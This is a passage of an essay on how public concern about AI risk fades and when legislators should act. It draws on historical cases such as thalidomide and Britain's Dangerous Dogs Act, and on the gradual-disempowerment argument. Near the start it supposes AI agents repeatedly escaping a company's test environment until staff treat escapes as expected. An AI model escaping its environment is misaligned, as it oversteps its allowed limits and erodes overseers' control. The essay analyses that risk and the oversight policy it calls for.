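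AI companies could easily repeat this. Suppose a company's rules forbid its agents to leave a test environment. One escapes without causing harm, and the company patches the hole and keeps going. After the fifth escape, staff might call a harmless one expected behaviour. Engineers are often right to accept a small fault, since they can't take every faulty machine out of service. A sensible check is whether the company set its limit for deviations before it saw any, or moved the limit afterwards to fit what had happened.

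### Harm without an alarming moment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that might never produce an accident. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, companies need customers with wages, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, employers and governments will have less reason to respond to what people want.

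Each loss of influence could make the next one more likely. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to please voters, and companies could use AI to lobby for rules that suit them. People might also rely on AI for news, advice and companionship, which would affect what they thought was worth resisting. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or an AI escaping human control. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose their influence permanently.

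The moving baseline would make such a change hard to notice, but people could also notice it and be unable to stop it. An employee who sees that her firm must automate or go bankrupt may be very worried and still help automate it. In that case, concern would stay high while the danger grew.

The argument depends on people failing to use the power they have now. Voters could press governments to tax AI companies and share the proceeds while those governments still need their votes. Norway has remained a democracy with a large oil income, although it was already a stable one when it found the oil. Many oil producers with weaker institutions have done worse.

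### Acting while people are paying attention

If concern can fade even though the danger remains, governments have a reason to act while people are still concerned. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused thousands of babies to be born with malformed limbs. That October, Congress passed a version of a drug industry bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to get through. Most people have since stopped thinking about thalidomide, but American companies still have to prove that new drugs work.

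Critics of hasty laws can use the same example. Thalidomide was unsafe, but the law's main new requirement was proof that drugs were effective. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and done patients more harm than good. Other researchers replied that the number had started falling before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries.

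Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 has fewer defenders. Parliament passed it about two months after a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl. It banned four types of dog, and police and courts had to argue over whether a dog's appearance matched a banned type. Hospital admissions for dog bites in England later rose. An AI law written in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in might likewise set strict rules for testing agents but do nothing about the slow loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

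Koçak and colleagues warn that when people don't understand what the experts disagree about, policy tends to follow swings in attention instead of new information. But if legislators wait for calm, they may lose interest as soon as their voters do. They could instead write the law during a quiet period and pass it when the public is alarmed. They can also require a review after a few years, so that a bad rule doesn't survive just because people have forgotten it.

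People who think it is too early to act could be equally specific. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers discover that aliens will land in thirty years. Yudkowsky says that someone who proposed doing nothing yet should have a schedule of what to do and when to start. For AI, a legislature could specify which test results would require outside inspection and which would require a company to stop training. It would have to choose those results before any company's model produced them.
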